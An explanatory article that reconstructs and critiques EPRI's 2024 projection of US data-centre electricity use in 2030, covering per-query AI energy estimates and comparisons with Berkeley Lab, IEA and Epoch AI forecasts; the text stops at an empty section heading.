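# EPRI's 2024 "Powering Intelligence" forecast of US data-centre electricity use

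## What EPRI published in May 2024

*Powering Intelligence* is a white paper on how much electricity US data centres use and might use by 2030. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body for the electricity industry, released it on 29 May 2024. The paper projected that data centres would use between 4.6% and 9.1% of US electricity in 2030, compared with about 4% in 2023. In February 2026, EPRI replaced that range with 9% to 17%.

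EPRI was founded in 1972, is based in Palo Alto, California, and works with more than 450 companies in 45 countries. Jordan Aljbour, Tom Wilson and Poorvi Patel led the study. They wrote for electricity companies, which have to decide what to build before they know which customers will come, because a developer can build a large data centre in one to three years but a new transmission line takes four years or more. Data centres were also getting bigger, and new sites of 100 to 1,000 megawatts were no longer unusual. EPRI equated a site of that size with 80,000 to 800,000 homes. Some grid connection requests were duplicates, because an owner and several developers could all ask about the same project, or one developer could ask in several places. Aljbour, Wilson and Patel wanted to know how fast national data-centre electricity use might grow, how much artificial intelligence would change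 it, and what both meant for planning the grid.

### Data centres and their electricity

A data centre is a building or room full of servers (computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere) and the equipment that powers and cools them. EPRI counted 5,381 in the United States in March 2024, about half the world's total. They range from server closets in office buildings to the "hyperscale" sites of cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hyperscale sites and co-location centres, where several businesses rent space for their own servers, account for 60% to 70% of the electricity demand from US data centres. EPRI left cryptocurrency mining out of the count.

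EPRI says computing equipment uses 40% to 50% of a data centre's electricity, cooling 30% to 40%, and everything else, such as backup power supplies, security and lighting, 10% to 30%. These proportions look out of date. A site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a computing share of 40% to 50% implies a PUE of 2 to 2.5. EPRI's own chart shows a US average of 2.5 in 2007 but only about 1.6 in recent years, which would give computing more than 60%. This matters for a forecast because better cooling can offset less of the growth in computing where operators have already cut non-computing energy use.

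Forecasters report data-centre demand as either energy or power. Energy, in terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours), is the electricity a data centre uses over a year. Power, in gigawatts (GW, a billion watts), is the rate at which it uses electricity at a given moment. A constant draw of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year, so EPRI's estimate of 152.1 TWh for 2023 is an average draw of about 17.4 GW. Facilities Dive, a trade publication, reported EPRI's projection alongside figures from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which put data-centre load at 19 GW in 2023 and 35 GW by the end of the decade. At a constant 35 GW, data centres would use about 307 TWh a year. But sites do not draw their maximum power every hour, so converting a forecast from gigawatts to terawatt-hours requires an assumption about how steadily they run.

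### Demand before 2024

Electricity use by US data centres grew through the 2000s as companies built out the internet. It levelled off after 2010, even though internet traffic rose nearly twelvefold in a decade by EPRI's figures, because servers became more efficient and companies moved their computing from small, wasteful server rooms to large cloud facilities. EPRI dates the return of growth to 2017 in one passage and to 2020 in another, and attributes it to cloud services, pandemic-era streaming and video calls, AI, and a slowdown in efficiency gains. Between 2017 and 2021 the combined electricity use of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft more than doubled.

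In early 2024, this record left it unclear whether efficiency gains would keep offsetting the demand for more processing. A forecast extrapolated from internet traffic in 2010 would have been far too high, and EPRI acknowledged that efficiency had largely offset that demand in the past. But average PUE had stopped falling, and a company could gain only once from moving out of its old server rooms. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had been public only since November 2022, too short a time to show how many people would use such tools or how heavily.

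Forecasters also disagreed about current electricity use. EPRI's chart shows a single historical line up to 2020 but a band for 2021 to 2023, because two datasets gave different levels. In its report on the white paper, S&P Global (2024) also cited an International Energy Agency projection that US data centres' use would rise from 200 TWh in 2022 to about 260 TWh in 2026, and a Boston Consulting Group projection that it would reach 7.5% of US electricity by 2030. The agency's figure for 2022 is nearly a third higher than EPRI's for 2023.

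### The four scenarios

EPRI published four growth paths, all starting from 152.1 TWh in 2023.

| 2024 scenario | Growth per year | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.7% | 196.3 | 4.6% |
| Moderate | 5% | 214.0 | 5.0% |
| High | 10% | 296.4 | 6.8% |
| Higher | 15% | 403.9 | 9.1% |

EPRI attached no probability to any of its four scenarios, so neither the top nor the middle of the 4.6% to 9.1% range was its best guess. The range is not a confidence interval either, because EPRI did not say how likely the true figure was to fall inside it. EPRI called the exercise a "bounding analysis" of sources it had surveyed by November 2023, with growth rates from market research, a consultancy and experts it had commissioned. The Low scenario combines limited public uptake of AI with large efficiency gains, and the Higher scenario combines a rapid spread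 of AI with small efficiency gains. The scenarios are unevenly spaced. In 2030, Low and Moderate differ by less than 18 TWh, while High and Higher differ by more than 107 TWh.

EPRI weighted the scenarios only in its map of the states in 2030, which uses the simple average of the four for convenience. On that average, data centres would use 36% of Virginia's electricity, up from about a quarter in 2023. In the Higher scenario, they would use 46%. Fifteen states, led by Virginia and Texas, accounted for 80% of the national data-centre load in 2023, and EPRI considered local strain on the grid a more serious problem than the national total.

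### AI's share and the figure of 2.9 watt-hours

EPRI estimated that AI applications used 10% to 20% of data-centre electricity at the time, or 15 to 30 TWh based on its 2023 figure, and that the share was rising fast. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, cites a more recent forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI servers will use 31% of data-centre electricity in 2026, which also suggests a rising share, although Gartner's figure is global.

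To show how AI might break the trend, EPRI compared the electricity use of single requests. A ChatGPT request used 2.9 watt-hours (Wh), roughly ten times as much as a Google search, which used about 0.3 Wh. EPRI took both numbers from *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, a 2023 commentary by Alex de Vries in the journal *Joule*.

De Vries calculated the figure of 2.9 Wh per request from estimates, not measurements. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, to run ChatGPT in early 2023, and that ChatGPT received 195 million requests a day. At 6.5 kilowatts each, around the clock, those servers would use 564 megawatt-hours a day, or 2.9 Wh per request. The calculation assumes the servers always run at full power, which is presumably why de Vries wrote "at most" before the number, a qualifier EPRI left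 out.

The figure for a search comes from a 2009 Google blog post. To cross-check the ratio, De Vries cited a remark by Alphabet's chairman that an exchange with a language model would likely cost ten times as much as a keyword search. The remark was about money, so it only weakly supports a ratio of energy use.

Most later estimates for a short chat answer are about a tenth of 2.9 Wh. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) redid the calculation for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. An answer of 500 tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word) takes about 100 trillion arithmetic operations if the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. An Nvidia H100 chip working at a tenth of its rated speed does that in about one second. Including its share of the power used by the server and the building, the chip draws roughly 1,050 watts, which over one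 second comes to about 0.3 Wh. Epoch AI attributed the gap mainly to length, since SemiAnalysis had assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output per request. SemiAnalysis's assumptions of older chips and full power added to the gap.

Companies then published their own figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh in a June 2025 blog post (quoted in Willison, 2025), but gave no method. Google researchers Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the machines that serve the Gemini assistant and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh. That figure includes idle machines, cooling and power losses. Counting only the active AI chips reduced it to 0.10 Wh, so published numbers differ partly because they include different things.

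Modelled estimates are similar. In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) estimated 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o query. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for large models and called the 2.9 Wh estimate outdated. They also warned that the 0.3 Wh figure for a web search probably overstates what a search uses today, so neither figure in the tenfold ratio is reliable. Bahi's database is the broadest comparison, with 134 published estimates adjusted to a common boundary. Its reference value for a short chat answer is 0.34 Wh, and de Vries's estimate is the highest of the 33 for that task.

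The 2.9 Wh figure may not have been too high in May 2024, when EPRI published. Elsworth and colleagues also found that the energy of the median Gemini prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, which would imply about 8 Wh in that month. This inference is rough, because Google's figures may not apply to OpenAI and the models behind Gemini changed over that year. But there is much better evidence that 2.9 Wh is wrong for an ordinary chat answer now than that it was wrong in May 2024.

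Meanwhile, people have begun to use AI for work that takes more energy. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a long reasoning query, in which the model writes out thousands of tokens of working, uses 3.91 Wh. Jegham and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 use more than 30 Wh on long prompts. Bahi gives 150 Wh for a task delegated to a coding agent, which calls a model many times. The evidence for agents is thin, since it comes from two people's logs of their own use. If Bahi's figure is roughly right, a billion people who each delegated ten such tasks a day would need about 63 GW, close to the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2026.

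None of this changes the table above, because EPRI did not calculate its totals from the number of requests. Chat alone could hardly account for totals that large. OpenAI reported a billion ChatGPT messages a day in December 2024. Even at 2.9 Wh each, that many messages would use about 1.1 TWh a year, less than 1% of EPRI's estimate for US data centres in 2023.

### Recommendations and press coverage

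EPRI recommended that operators make data centres more efficient and more flexible, for example by shifting computing to hours or places with cheaper and cleaner electricity. It urged developers and utilities to work out power needs and timing together, and suggested that backup generators running on clean fuels could support the grid. It also called for better forecasting of large single loads, the subject of a research programme it had started in late 2023.

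EPRI and most of the coverage led with the top of the range. EPRI's press release for the study (EPRI, 2024) opened with "up to 9%" and gave the full range two paragraphs later. Reuters' *Data centers could use 9% of US electricity by 2030* (2024) omitted "up to" from its headline but included it in the first sentence. Quinn's E&E News article, *Data centers may use 9 percent of US electricity by 2030* (2024), opened with only the High and Higher scenarios and linked both to "steady rates of AI adoption", although EPRI had linked the Higher scenario to a rapid expansion. S&P Global was an exception and gave 4.6% to 9.1% in its first sentence. In autumn 2025, EPRI's own magazine, EPRI Journal (2025), was still citing the study for "as much as nine percent".

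## How the 2030 range was calculated

Anyone with a calculator can rebuild the range of 4.6% to 9.1%. EPRI started from an estimate of what data centres used in 2023, applied one constant growth rate per scenario for seven years, and assumed that all other electricity use would grow by 1% a year. With g as the growth rate, the calculation takes two formulas:

Use in 2030 = 152.1 TWh × (1 + g)^7

Share in 2030 = data-centre use ÷ (data-centre use + other use)

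EPRI did not count chips, servers or construction projects for these totals, so AI affects the answer only through the choice of g.

### The base-year load

The 152.1 TWh figure is an average of differing estimates. EPRI cites market surveys by two property firms, CBRE and Cushman & Wakefield, and federal electricity statistics as the sources for its chart of the two datasets, so the datasets are probably the firms' surveys. Such surveys report capacity in megawatts, so EPRI had to assume how much of that capacity the sites use.

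EPRI published 2023 loads for 44 states, which add up exactly to the national total. Of these figures, 27 are a whole number of megawatts multiplied by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. Hawaii and Kansas, for example, each have 8,760 megawatt-hours (MWh), the annual use of a constant one-megawatt load. EPRI does not explain the pattern. The most likely reason is that it took capacity from a list and assumed constant use, but this is an inference.

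If so, those figures are probably too high, because data centres rarely draw their listed capacity. Five months later, EPRI's *Powering Data Centers* (2024) assumed that average load was 70% to 90% of listed capacity. It also noted that the Virginia utility Dominion had about 5 GW of listed capacity in its territory in 2023, but a metered peak of about 3.1 GW. The 27 states hold less than a quarter of the base-year load, so scaling them down to 70% to 90% would cut the national figure by only 4 to 11 TWh. Virginia's 33.9 TWh matters more. It equals an average draw of almost 3.9 GW, which is above Dominion's metered peak, though Dominion does not serve the whole state.

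General electricity statistics can only partly check EPRI's estimates. EPRI estimated that data-centre use in Virginia grew by about 15 TWh between 2020 and 2023, which closely matched the rise in the state's commercial electricity use. In Arizona, it could not detect the growth it had estimated. Nationally, it estimated an increase of around 90 TWh over the same period, about 2% of total load. Weather, the economy and electricity savings elsewhere could easily hide a change of that size.

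The May 2024 range excludes cryptocurrency mining, which EPRI estimated used about 110 TWh worldwide in 2022, roughly a third as much as conventional data centres. EPRI included mining in its October 2024 scenarios and again in 2026, so part of any difference between those ranges and the May 2024 one comes from counting mining.

### Where the four growth rates came from

The Low scenario's 3.7% annual growth rate comes from a projection of the industry's finances that the market-data company Statista made before ChatGPT came out. Revenue is only a loose guide to electricity use. In a later edition of the outlook, Statista's *Data Center*, network equipment makes up $52 billion of the $123 billion in US revenue expected for 2024. In that edition, Statista also projected that revenue would grow by 11.48% a year from 2024 to 2029. Applying that rate to the base-year load would give about 325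 TWh in 2030, more than EPRI's High scenario. The bottom of the published range therefore depended heavily on which edition EPRI used.

EPRI took the 5% rate in its Moderate scenario and the 15% rate in its Higher scenario from expert assessments it had commissioned. A third commissioned assessment supported 10%. The report's reference list includes interviews that the research firm PreScouter conducted in 2023, but EPRI did not publish the experts' names or reasoning. Readers can therefore check the arithmetic but have to take the rates on trust. Using 15% instead of 5% raises the forecast for 2030 by 190 TWh.

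For the High scenario's 10%, EPRI also relied on the consultancy McKinsey. Bangalore, Bhan and colleagues (2023), in *Investing in the rising data center economy*, forecast that US demand would rise from 17 GW in 2022 to 35 GW in 2030. They call this about 10% a year, although it works out at 9.4%. The figures measure the power needed by the servers, storage and networks that data centres can house, so they describe capacity more than energy used. They wrote for investors in January 2023, and their argument does not rely on generative AI. They mention AI mainly as a way to run cooling systems more efficiently.

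McKinsey raised its forecast less than four months after EPRI's paper. Its *AI's power binge* summarises a September 2024 estimate in which US data centres' electricity use grows from 147 TWh in 2023 to 606 TWh in 2030. That is about 22% a year, more than double the McKinsey rate EPRI had used. Applied to EPRI's starting point, the higher rate gives about 627 TWh in 2030.

A bounding analysis like EPRI's gives a range that spans the estimates collected, and the true figure can fall outside that range if all the estimates omit the same factor. EPRI's cut-off for sources was November 2023, so they were all at least six months old on publication, and expectations of AI were changing fast in that period.

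Two of the four growth rates also look low compared with EPRI's own estimate of past growth. EPRI's October paper estimated that data centres' share of US electricity use rose from around 2% in 2017 to 4% in 2023 while total use stayed largely flat, which implies growth of about 12% a year. The Low and Moderate scenarios therefore assumed that growth would immediately fall by more than half. A surge in cryptocurrency mining in 2021 inflates the 12% somewhat, but the October paper still used average rates of 6%, 12% and 18%, and described the 6% case as "a relatively rapid slowing".

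Each rate also combines growth in computing, which raises electricity use, with gains in efficiency, which lower it. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025), a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center funded by the chip company Nvidia, treats the two separately. It reports that computing efficiency has doubled about every 2.6 years since 2000. If that pace continued, computing would have to grow by about 35% a year to produce the Low scenario and about 50% a year to produce the Higher one. EPRI gave no such breakdown, so someone who learned in 2025 that people were using AI more than expected, or that chips were improving faster, could not have worked out how much to adjust the forecast.

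### Other electricity use and the Higher scenario in full

To express data-centre use as a share of US electricity, EPRI also needed a figure for all other electricity use. It published its assumption that this other use would grow 1% a year, but not the resulting total for 2030. Any total between about 4,030 and 4,060 TWh reproduces all four published shares after rounding.

In the Higher scenario, data-centre use grows 15% a year for seven years, which multiplies the 2023 level of 152.1 TWh by 1.15^7, or 2.66, to give 404.6 TWh in 2030. EPRI published 403.9 TWh, which corresponds to 14.97% annual growth. With other use at 4,040 TWh, data centres' share is 403.9 ÷ (403.9 + 4,040), or 9.1%. At 1% annual growth, other use would have been about 3,770 TWh in 2023 and data centres' share 3.9%, in line with EPRI's "about 4%".

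EPRI assumed that electricity use outside data centres would grow by 1% a year, faster than in the recent past. In slides for a talk, Koomey (2026) puts growth in total US electricity use at 0.3% a year from 2005 to 2023, with none after 2018. Data centres were growing in those last five years, so all other use must have fallen slightly. EPRI expected electric vehicles, heat pumps and new factories to reverse that. According to Koomey, total use grew by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, faster than the 1.1% to 1.8% a year that EPRI's four scenarios imply. Those totals include data centres, so they do not by themselves show that 1% was too low for other uses.

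Other forecasters have assumed faster growth in electricity use outside data centres. McKinsey's published shares imply growth of roughly 2.5% a year. Koomey and colleagues divided EPRI's highest projection by total electricity use in a scenario where vehicles, heating and industry switch to electricity quickly, which put data centres at about 8% of the total in 2030. The projected data-centre use was the same, and only the total had changed. A share can therefore fall while the load on the grid rises, which makes it an awkward number for planning.

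Growth in other electricity use is the least important of the three inputs. In the Higher scenario, data centres would account for 9.7% of US electricity use in 2030 if other use did not grow, and 8.5% if it grew by 2% a year. Raising data-centre growth from 15% to 20% a year would increase their share to 11.9%.

### The bands around the published shares

EPRI drew each of its four scenarios as a band whose width carries forward the uncertainty about electricity use in 2023. It gave percentages only for the midpoints of these bands, so the full range is wider than 4.6% to 9.1%.

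How much wider the range would be depends on the uncertainty in the 2023 load, because the formula multiplies any error in that figure. In the Higher scenario, an error of 1 TWh in 2023 becomes an error of about 2.7 TWh in 2030. If the 2023 figure could be wrong by 10% in either direction, a margin chosen only for illustration, the range would run from about 4.2% to 9.9%. EPRI's headline figure of "up to 9%" would then be in the middle of the Higher scenario's band.

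### What a constant rate leaves out

Because the forecast uses a constant growth rate, the annual increase in electricity use gets larger each year. In the Higher scenario, it rises from about 23 TWh in 2024 to 53 TWh in 2030. In McKinsey's later estimate, growth speeds up to about 30% in 2026 and slows to 14% in 2029. In October 2024, EPRI also replaced its constant rate with one that starts high and then falls. Utilities need to know the timing of growth as well as the 2030 total to decide when to start building transmission lines.

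The method also leaves out what companies had already ordered or begun to build, even where EPRI had the information. An appendix to the white paper describes construction under way in five of the country's main markets (Dallas, Silicon Valley, Chicago, New York and Atlanta) that was expected to raise power demand in each by 50% or more. National use grows by only 29% by 2030 in the Low scenario and 41% in the Moderate scenario.

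EPRI considered projections based on utility applications to be likely upper bounds, because so many requests are duplicates or speculative. Using a growth rate avoids that problem. It also lets a reader who finds 10% implausible substitute another number and quickly recalculate the forecast, which is not possible with most energy models. But EPRI's formula didn't account for individual projects at all, including half-built data centres, which are much firmer evidence of future demand than applications.

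### The state projections

EPRI made its state projections by applying the same national growth rates to each state's 2023 data-centre load, again with other use growing by 1% a year. Virginia's data centres used 33.9 TWh in 2023, or 25.6% of the state's electricity, which leaves about 98.4 TWh for all other uses. In the Higher scenario, data centres use 89.9 TWh in 2030 and other uses about 105.5 TWh, which raises the data-centre share to 46.0%.

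| State | Data-centre use in 2023 (TWh) | Share of state's electricity in 2023 | Use in 2030, Higher scenario (TWh) | Share in 2030, Higher scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 33.85 | 25.59% | 89.88 | 46.00% |
| Texas | 21.81 | 4.59% | 57.92 | 10.64% |
| Georgia | 6.18 | 4.26% | 16.40 | 9.92% |
| Indiana | 0.19 | 0.19% | 0.51 | 0.48% |
| Louisiana | 0.08 | 0.08% | 0.21 | 0.20% |

Because the forecast applies the same growth rate to every state, the states rank in the same order in 2030 as in 2023, and those with almost no data centres in 2023 still have almost none. Six states, including Mississippi and West Virginia, are missing from EPRI's table, so the method could not project data centres there at any growth rate.

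EPRI warned that "load growth is unlikely to be spread evenly", because developers look for good internet connections, cheap power and land, and skilled workers. It also said that its figures did not reflect the regional growth rates in utilities' recently published plans. For example, according to Koomey and colleagues, Georgia Power forecast in 2023 that its total generation would rise by about 75% by 2033, or nearly 6% a year. EPRI's Higher scenario has Georgia's total electricity use growing by less than 2% a year. Georgia Power does not supply the whole state, and a utility's forecast can be too high, but neither of these explains a threefold difference.

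Much more growth is now expected in states that had few data centres. In its 2026 Medium scenario, EPRI put Indiana's share in 2030 above 20%, compared with a maximum of 0.48% two years earlier. Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana could use as much energy as all of Connecticut, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). If that means electricity, it would be about 28 TWh a year, based on the state totals in EPRI's table, or some 130 times the Higher scenario's figure for all data centres in Louisiana. A list of projects drawn up in 2023 might also have missed Hyperion, but planners could have added it once Meta announced it. Applying a growth rate to Louisiana's nine megawatts would never have produced a figure close to the site's demand.

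## How Berkeley Lab's equipment-based estimates compare

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) estimates data-centre energy use for the US Department of Energy. It starts from the equipment companies buy, which EPRI's formula left out. Its researchers count the servers and AI chips in US data centres and multiply by the power each one draws, a method they call a bottom-up model. In December 2024, they projected that data centres would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. EPRI's Higher scenario reaches only about 306 TWh that year.

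The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) notes that bottom-up models, which count equipment, have historically shown slower growth than other methods. Berkeley Lab's previous edition, from 2016, projected that electricity use would stay flat until 2020 if trends at the time continued. It did not account for the rise of AI, and the 2024 report's estimates for 2018 to 2020 are higher than every scenario in the 2016 edition.

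### From shipments to electricity use

Berkeley Lab takes its shipment figures for ordinary servers and AI accelerators from the research firms IDC and Omdia. AI accelerators are chips, such as GPUs or Google's TPUs, designed for the calculations that AI models need. To find the installed base (the equipment switched on in a given year), the researchers add new shipments to the previous year's base and subtract equipment that has reached the end of an assumed lifetime.

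The 2026 edition assumes that servers with accelerators last five years, so every such server in use in 2030 would have shipped in 2026 or later. But the data on actual shipments end in 2025. Existing orders give forecasters some indication of shipments over the next six months to two years. Beyond that, Berkeley Lab depends on IDC's forecasts much as EPRI depended on its own growth rates.

The next step is to estimate how much power each server draws on average over a year. A server's rated power is the maximum on its specification sheet, which it rarely if ever reaches. With U as utilisation, or how hard the server works on average as a fraction of its maximum, the formula is:

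Average power = (operating power × U) + (idle power × (1 − U))

For AI servers, Berkeley Lab sets operating power at 70% of rated power and idle power at 20%. Both figures are based on measurements of servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which averaged 74% of rated power across a set of training runs and drew about 18% when idle.

Such a server has a rated power of 10.2 kW, so it draws 7.14 kW when working and 2.04 kW when idle. If it trains AI models at 80% utilisation, its average power is 7.14 × 0.8 + 2.04 × 0.2, or about 6.1 kW, which comes to 54 MWh over the 8,760 hours in a year. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.145, Berkeley Lab's 2024 average for AI sites, accounts for cooling and power losses and brings the total to about 61 MWh. A million of these servers would use 61 TWh a year, or 40% of EPRI's base-year load.

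Shehabi and colleagues repeat the calculation for each type of server and for storage and network equipment. They simulate PUE using cooling designs and records from 965 weather stations. The simulations assume that cooling systems run as designed, which they acknowledge "is rarely the case", so actual electricity use may be somewhat higher.

### Both forecasts in 2028

Shehabi and colleagues estimated that data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. They projected that this share would reach 6.7% to 12.0% in 2028. EPRI did not publish figures for 2028, but they can be calculated from its growth rates.

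| Projection | Use in 2023 (TWh) | Growth per year | Use in 2028 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI 2024, Low | 152 | 3.7% | 182 |
| EPRI 2024, Moderate | 152 | 5% | 194 |
| EPRI 2024, High | 152 | 10% | 245 |
| EPRI 2024, Higher | 152 | 15% | 306 |
| Berkeley Lab 2024, lower bound | 176 | 13% | 325 |
| Berkeley Lab 2024, upper bound | 176 | 27% | 580 |

Even EPRI's Higher scenario, at 306 TWh in 2028, is below Berkeley Lab's lowest figure of 325 TWh. This gap comes entirely from EPRI's lower starting level, since the Higher scenario grows faster than Berkeley Lab's lower bound. If the Higher scenario had started from Berkeley Lab's 176 TWh, it would have reached 354 TWh, inside Berkeley Lab's range.

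Berkeley Lab's upper bound exceeds EPRI's Higher scenario by 274 TWh, mostly because of faster growth. The higher starting point of 176 TWh accounts for 48 TWh of the gap, and growth of 27% a year instead of 15% accounts for the other 226 TWh.

Berkeley Lab published seven months after EPRI and could use newer information. Its upper bound uses a 2024 IDC forecast with far more GPU shipments than IDC had expected a year earlier. For the lower bound, Berkeley Lab used IDC's 2023 forecast, which is about as old as EPRI's sources, and assumed that the burst of AI activity in late 2024 would not last. Newer information therefore explains much of the difference between the two organizations' upper estimates but little of the difference between their lower ones.

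Shehabi and colleagues cite "Powering Intelligence" as an example of extrapolating from utilities' load forecasts, which have tended to be too high. That description doesn't quite fit, because EPRI took its growth rates from market research and experts. Shehabi and colleagues also warn that extrapolation compounds any error in its inputs. This warning does apply to EPRI's forecast, although the forecast was lower than Berkeley Lab's.

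### The June 2026 update

Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) updated the model and extended it to 2030 in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. Their central projection, the Reference Case, is 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of the earlier range. It rises to 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity. AI servers account for 55% of the 2030 figure, not counting the electricity used to cool them. EPRI's formula would need growth of about 23% a year from 2023 to reach the same 2030 total.

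They also changed a few assumptions at a time to see how much the result moved.

| Scenario for 2030 | Change from the Reference Case | Use (TWh) | Difference | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference Case | None | 649 | None | 11.8% |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer AI accelerators | 578 | −10.8% | 10.5% |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | AI servers last four years, not five | 590 | −9.1% | 10.7% |
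| High ASIC | 15% more custom AI chips | 664 | +2.4% | 12.1% |
| High Inference Energy | Servers that run finished AI models idle at higher power and work harder | 782 | +20.6% | 14.2% |
| Lower bound | All low values together | 521 | −19.6% | 9.5% |
| Upper bound | All high values together | 843 | +29.9% | 15.3% |

Smith and colleagues think it unlikely that every assumption would be wrong in the same direction, and call the outer bounds a "stress test". Like EPRI, they assign no probabilities. They leave out technological breakthroughs, changes in the market and shortages of grid power, so actual use could fall outside the bounds. Still, their lower bound is 29% above the 404 TWh in EPRI's Higher scenario.

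### The least certain assumptions

Inference, which means running a trained model to answer users, has the biggest single effect. Companies install enough inference servers for the busiest hours, so many are lightly used the rest of the time. The Reference Case assumes 20% utilisation in 2030 and idle power at 20% of the rated maximum. Under those assumptions, the eight-chip server in the example above would average 3.1 kW, more than half of it from idling. Raising both figures to 30%, as in the High Inference Energy scenario, increases the average to 4.3 kW.

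Neither figure is well supported. The power measurements come from training runs, and Smith and colleagues found no verifiable data on how heavily companies use inference servers. Some industry experts told them that idle power could be as high as 50% of the rated maximum, because operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chip company supported an idle figure of 20%, but could not say whether customers change the settings after installation. If idle power were 50% and utilisation stayed at 20%, the example server would average 5.5 kW. The upper bound assumes idle power of only 30%, so it may be too low.

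Server lifetimes are also uncertain. Reported lifetimes are one to three years for some AI chips and more than five for others. A shorter lifetime lowers the projection because Smith and colleagues keep purchases the same, reasoning that buyers have already allowed for wear. If operators instead bought replacements for chips that failed early, most of the reduction would disappear.

Custom chips are harder to count than standard GPUs because the companies that design them rarely say how many they install. IDC's US forecast includes every custom AI chip shipped worldwide, even though Google runs some of its TPUs in Europe and Asia. This makes the Reference Case too high by an unknown amount. Omdia's count of custom chips is much higher than IDC's, but may include some that aren't used for AI.

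### What Berkeley Lab corrected

Two of the corrections since 2024 lowered the projection. Shehabi and colleagues had assumed 40% utilisation for inference, based on conversations with industry experts. Several experts later said this was much too high, and Smith and colleagues halved it for 2030. In the example, this cuts average power from 4.1 to 3.1 kW. IDC also reduced its estimates of GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024, and cut its forecasts of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half.

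Other changes raised the 2028 projection. Newer chips draw more power, and IDC's revenue forecasts rose while its unit forecasts fell, because companies are buying fewer but more powerful chips. Smith and colleagues also added custom chips, which made up 27% of accelerator shipments in 2024 but were omitted from the 2024 edition. IDC's forecast for all servers shipped in 2028 rose by 20%. On balance, the projection stayed near the middle of the old range.

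Large corrections in opposite directions partly cancelled out, so that stability does not prove the model is accurate. Readers can see and judge each correction, which is an advantage over EPRI's method. If they learn that inference servers are busier than Berkeley Lab assumes, they can work out roughly how much electricity that adds.

### Why percentages mislead

Berkeley Lab's 2026 range starts at 9.5%, just above the 9.1% at the top of EPRI's 2024 range, but the two figures differ by 117 TWh of electricity. The percentages are close because Berkeley Lab divides by a much larger total.

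Smith and colleagues use a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which is responsible for grid reliability. If NERC counts data centres as Berkeley Lab does, its forecast implies that all other electricity use will grow by 926 TWh, or 24%, between 2024 and 2030. That is more than 3.5% a year, while EPRI assumed 1%. At EPRI's growth rate, the same 649 TWh of data-centre use would be about 13.8% of US electricity instead of 11.8%. The faster growth implied by NERC's forecast would lower the data-centre share in EPRI's Higher scenario from 9.1% to about 7.7%.

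NERC's implied growth looks high. The International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts in *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* that US electricity use will grow by nearly 2% a year, with data centres responsible for about half of the increase. This leaves roughly 1% a year for everything else, the rate EPRI assumed. NERC may expect more data-centre use than Berkeley Lab does, in which case some of the 926 TWh is data-centre use.

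Berkeley Lab's 2030 percentages all imply the same national total of about 5,500 TWh, even though the upper bound includes an extra 194 TWh of data-centre use. Adding that 194 TWh to the national total would reduce the upper bound from 15.3% to about 14.8%.

### Estimates from the IEA and Epoch AI

The IEA also builds its projections from server shipments, but its figure for the United States is much lower than Berkeley Lab's. *Energy demand from AI*, part of an April 2025 IEA report, projects that US data centres will use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 130%. That puts 2030 use at around 430 TWh, close to EPRI's Higher scenario and below Berkeley Lab's lower bound. The IEA's 2024 estimate, about 185 TWh, is close to Berkeley Lab's, so projected growth accounts for almost all of the difference. Smith and colleagues attribute it mainly to assumptions about future shipments.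 Bottom-up modelling therefore still leaves the forecast uncertain, since two similar models can differ by more than 200 TWh.

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from 2026, projects that data centres worldwide will use 950 TWh in 2030, barely more than the 945 TWh in the agency's earlier projection. The IEA accepts that investment is booming but expects shortages of memory chips, electrical equipment and grid connections to hold back construction in the next few years. If this projection and Berkeley Lab's Reference Case were both right, the United States would account for 68% of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2030. The IEA's 2025 figures imply a share of about 45%, so at least one of the two projections is probably wrong by a wide margin.

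*Scaling Intelligence*, an August 2025 study by EPRI and the research group Epoch AI, covers AI alone. It puts the power capacity of US AI data centres at about 5 GW, rising to more than 50 GW by 2030. The researchers started from an estimate of 10 GW worldwide and assumed that half was in the United States. Extending trends in chip deliveries, chip production and technology companies' investment gave 50 to 70 GW for the United States, while a forecast of much slower investment growth gave 30 GW. The researchers caution that the individual projections "are not robust evidence about future growth".

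The study assumes 70% utilisation when it converts electricity use into capacity. At that rate, 50 GW of capacity would use about 307 TWh a year, more than the entire increase of about 252 TWh for all data centres between 2023 and 2030 in EPRI's Higher scenario. EPRI and Epoch AI noted that the May 2024 projections came before much of the evidence on AI uptake and investment.

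## How demand has tracked and why EPRI raised its range

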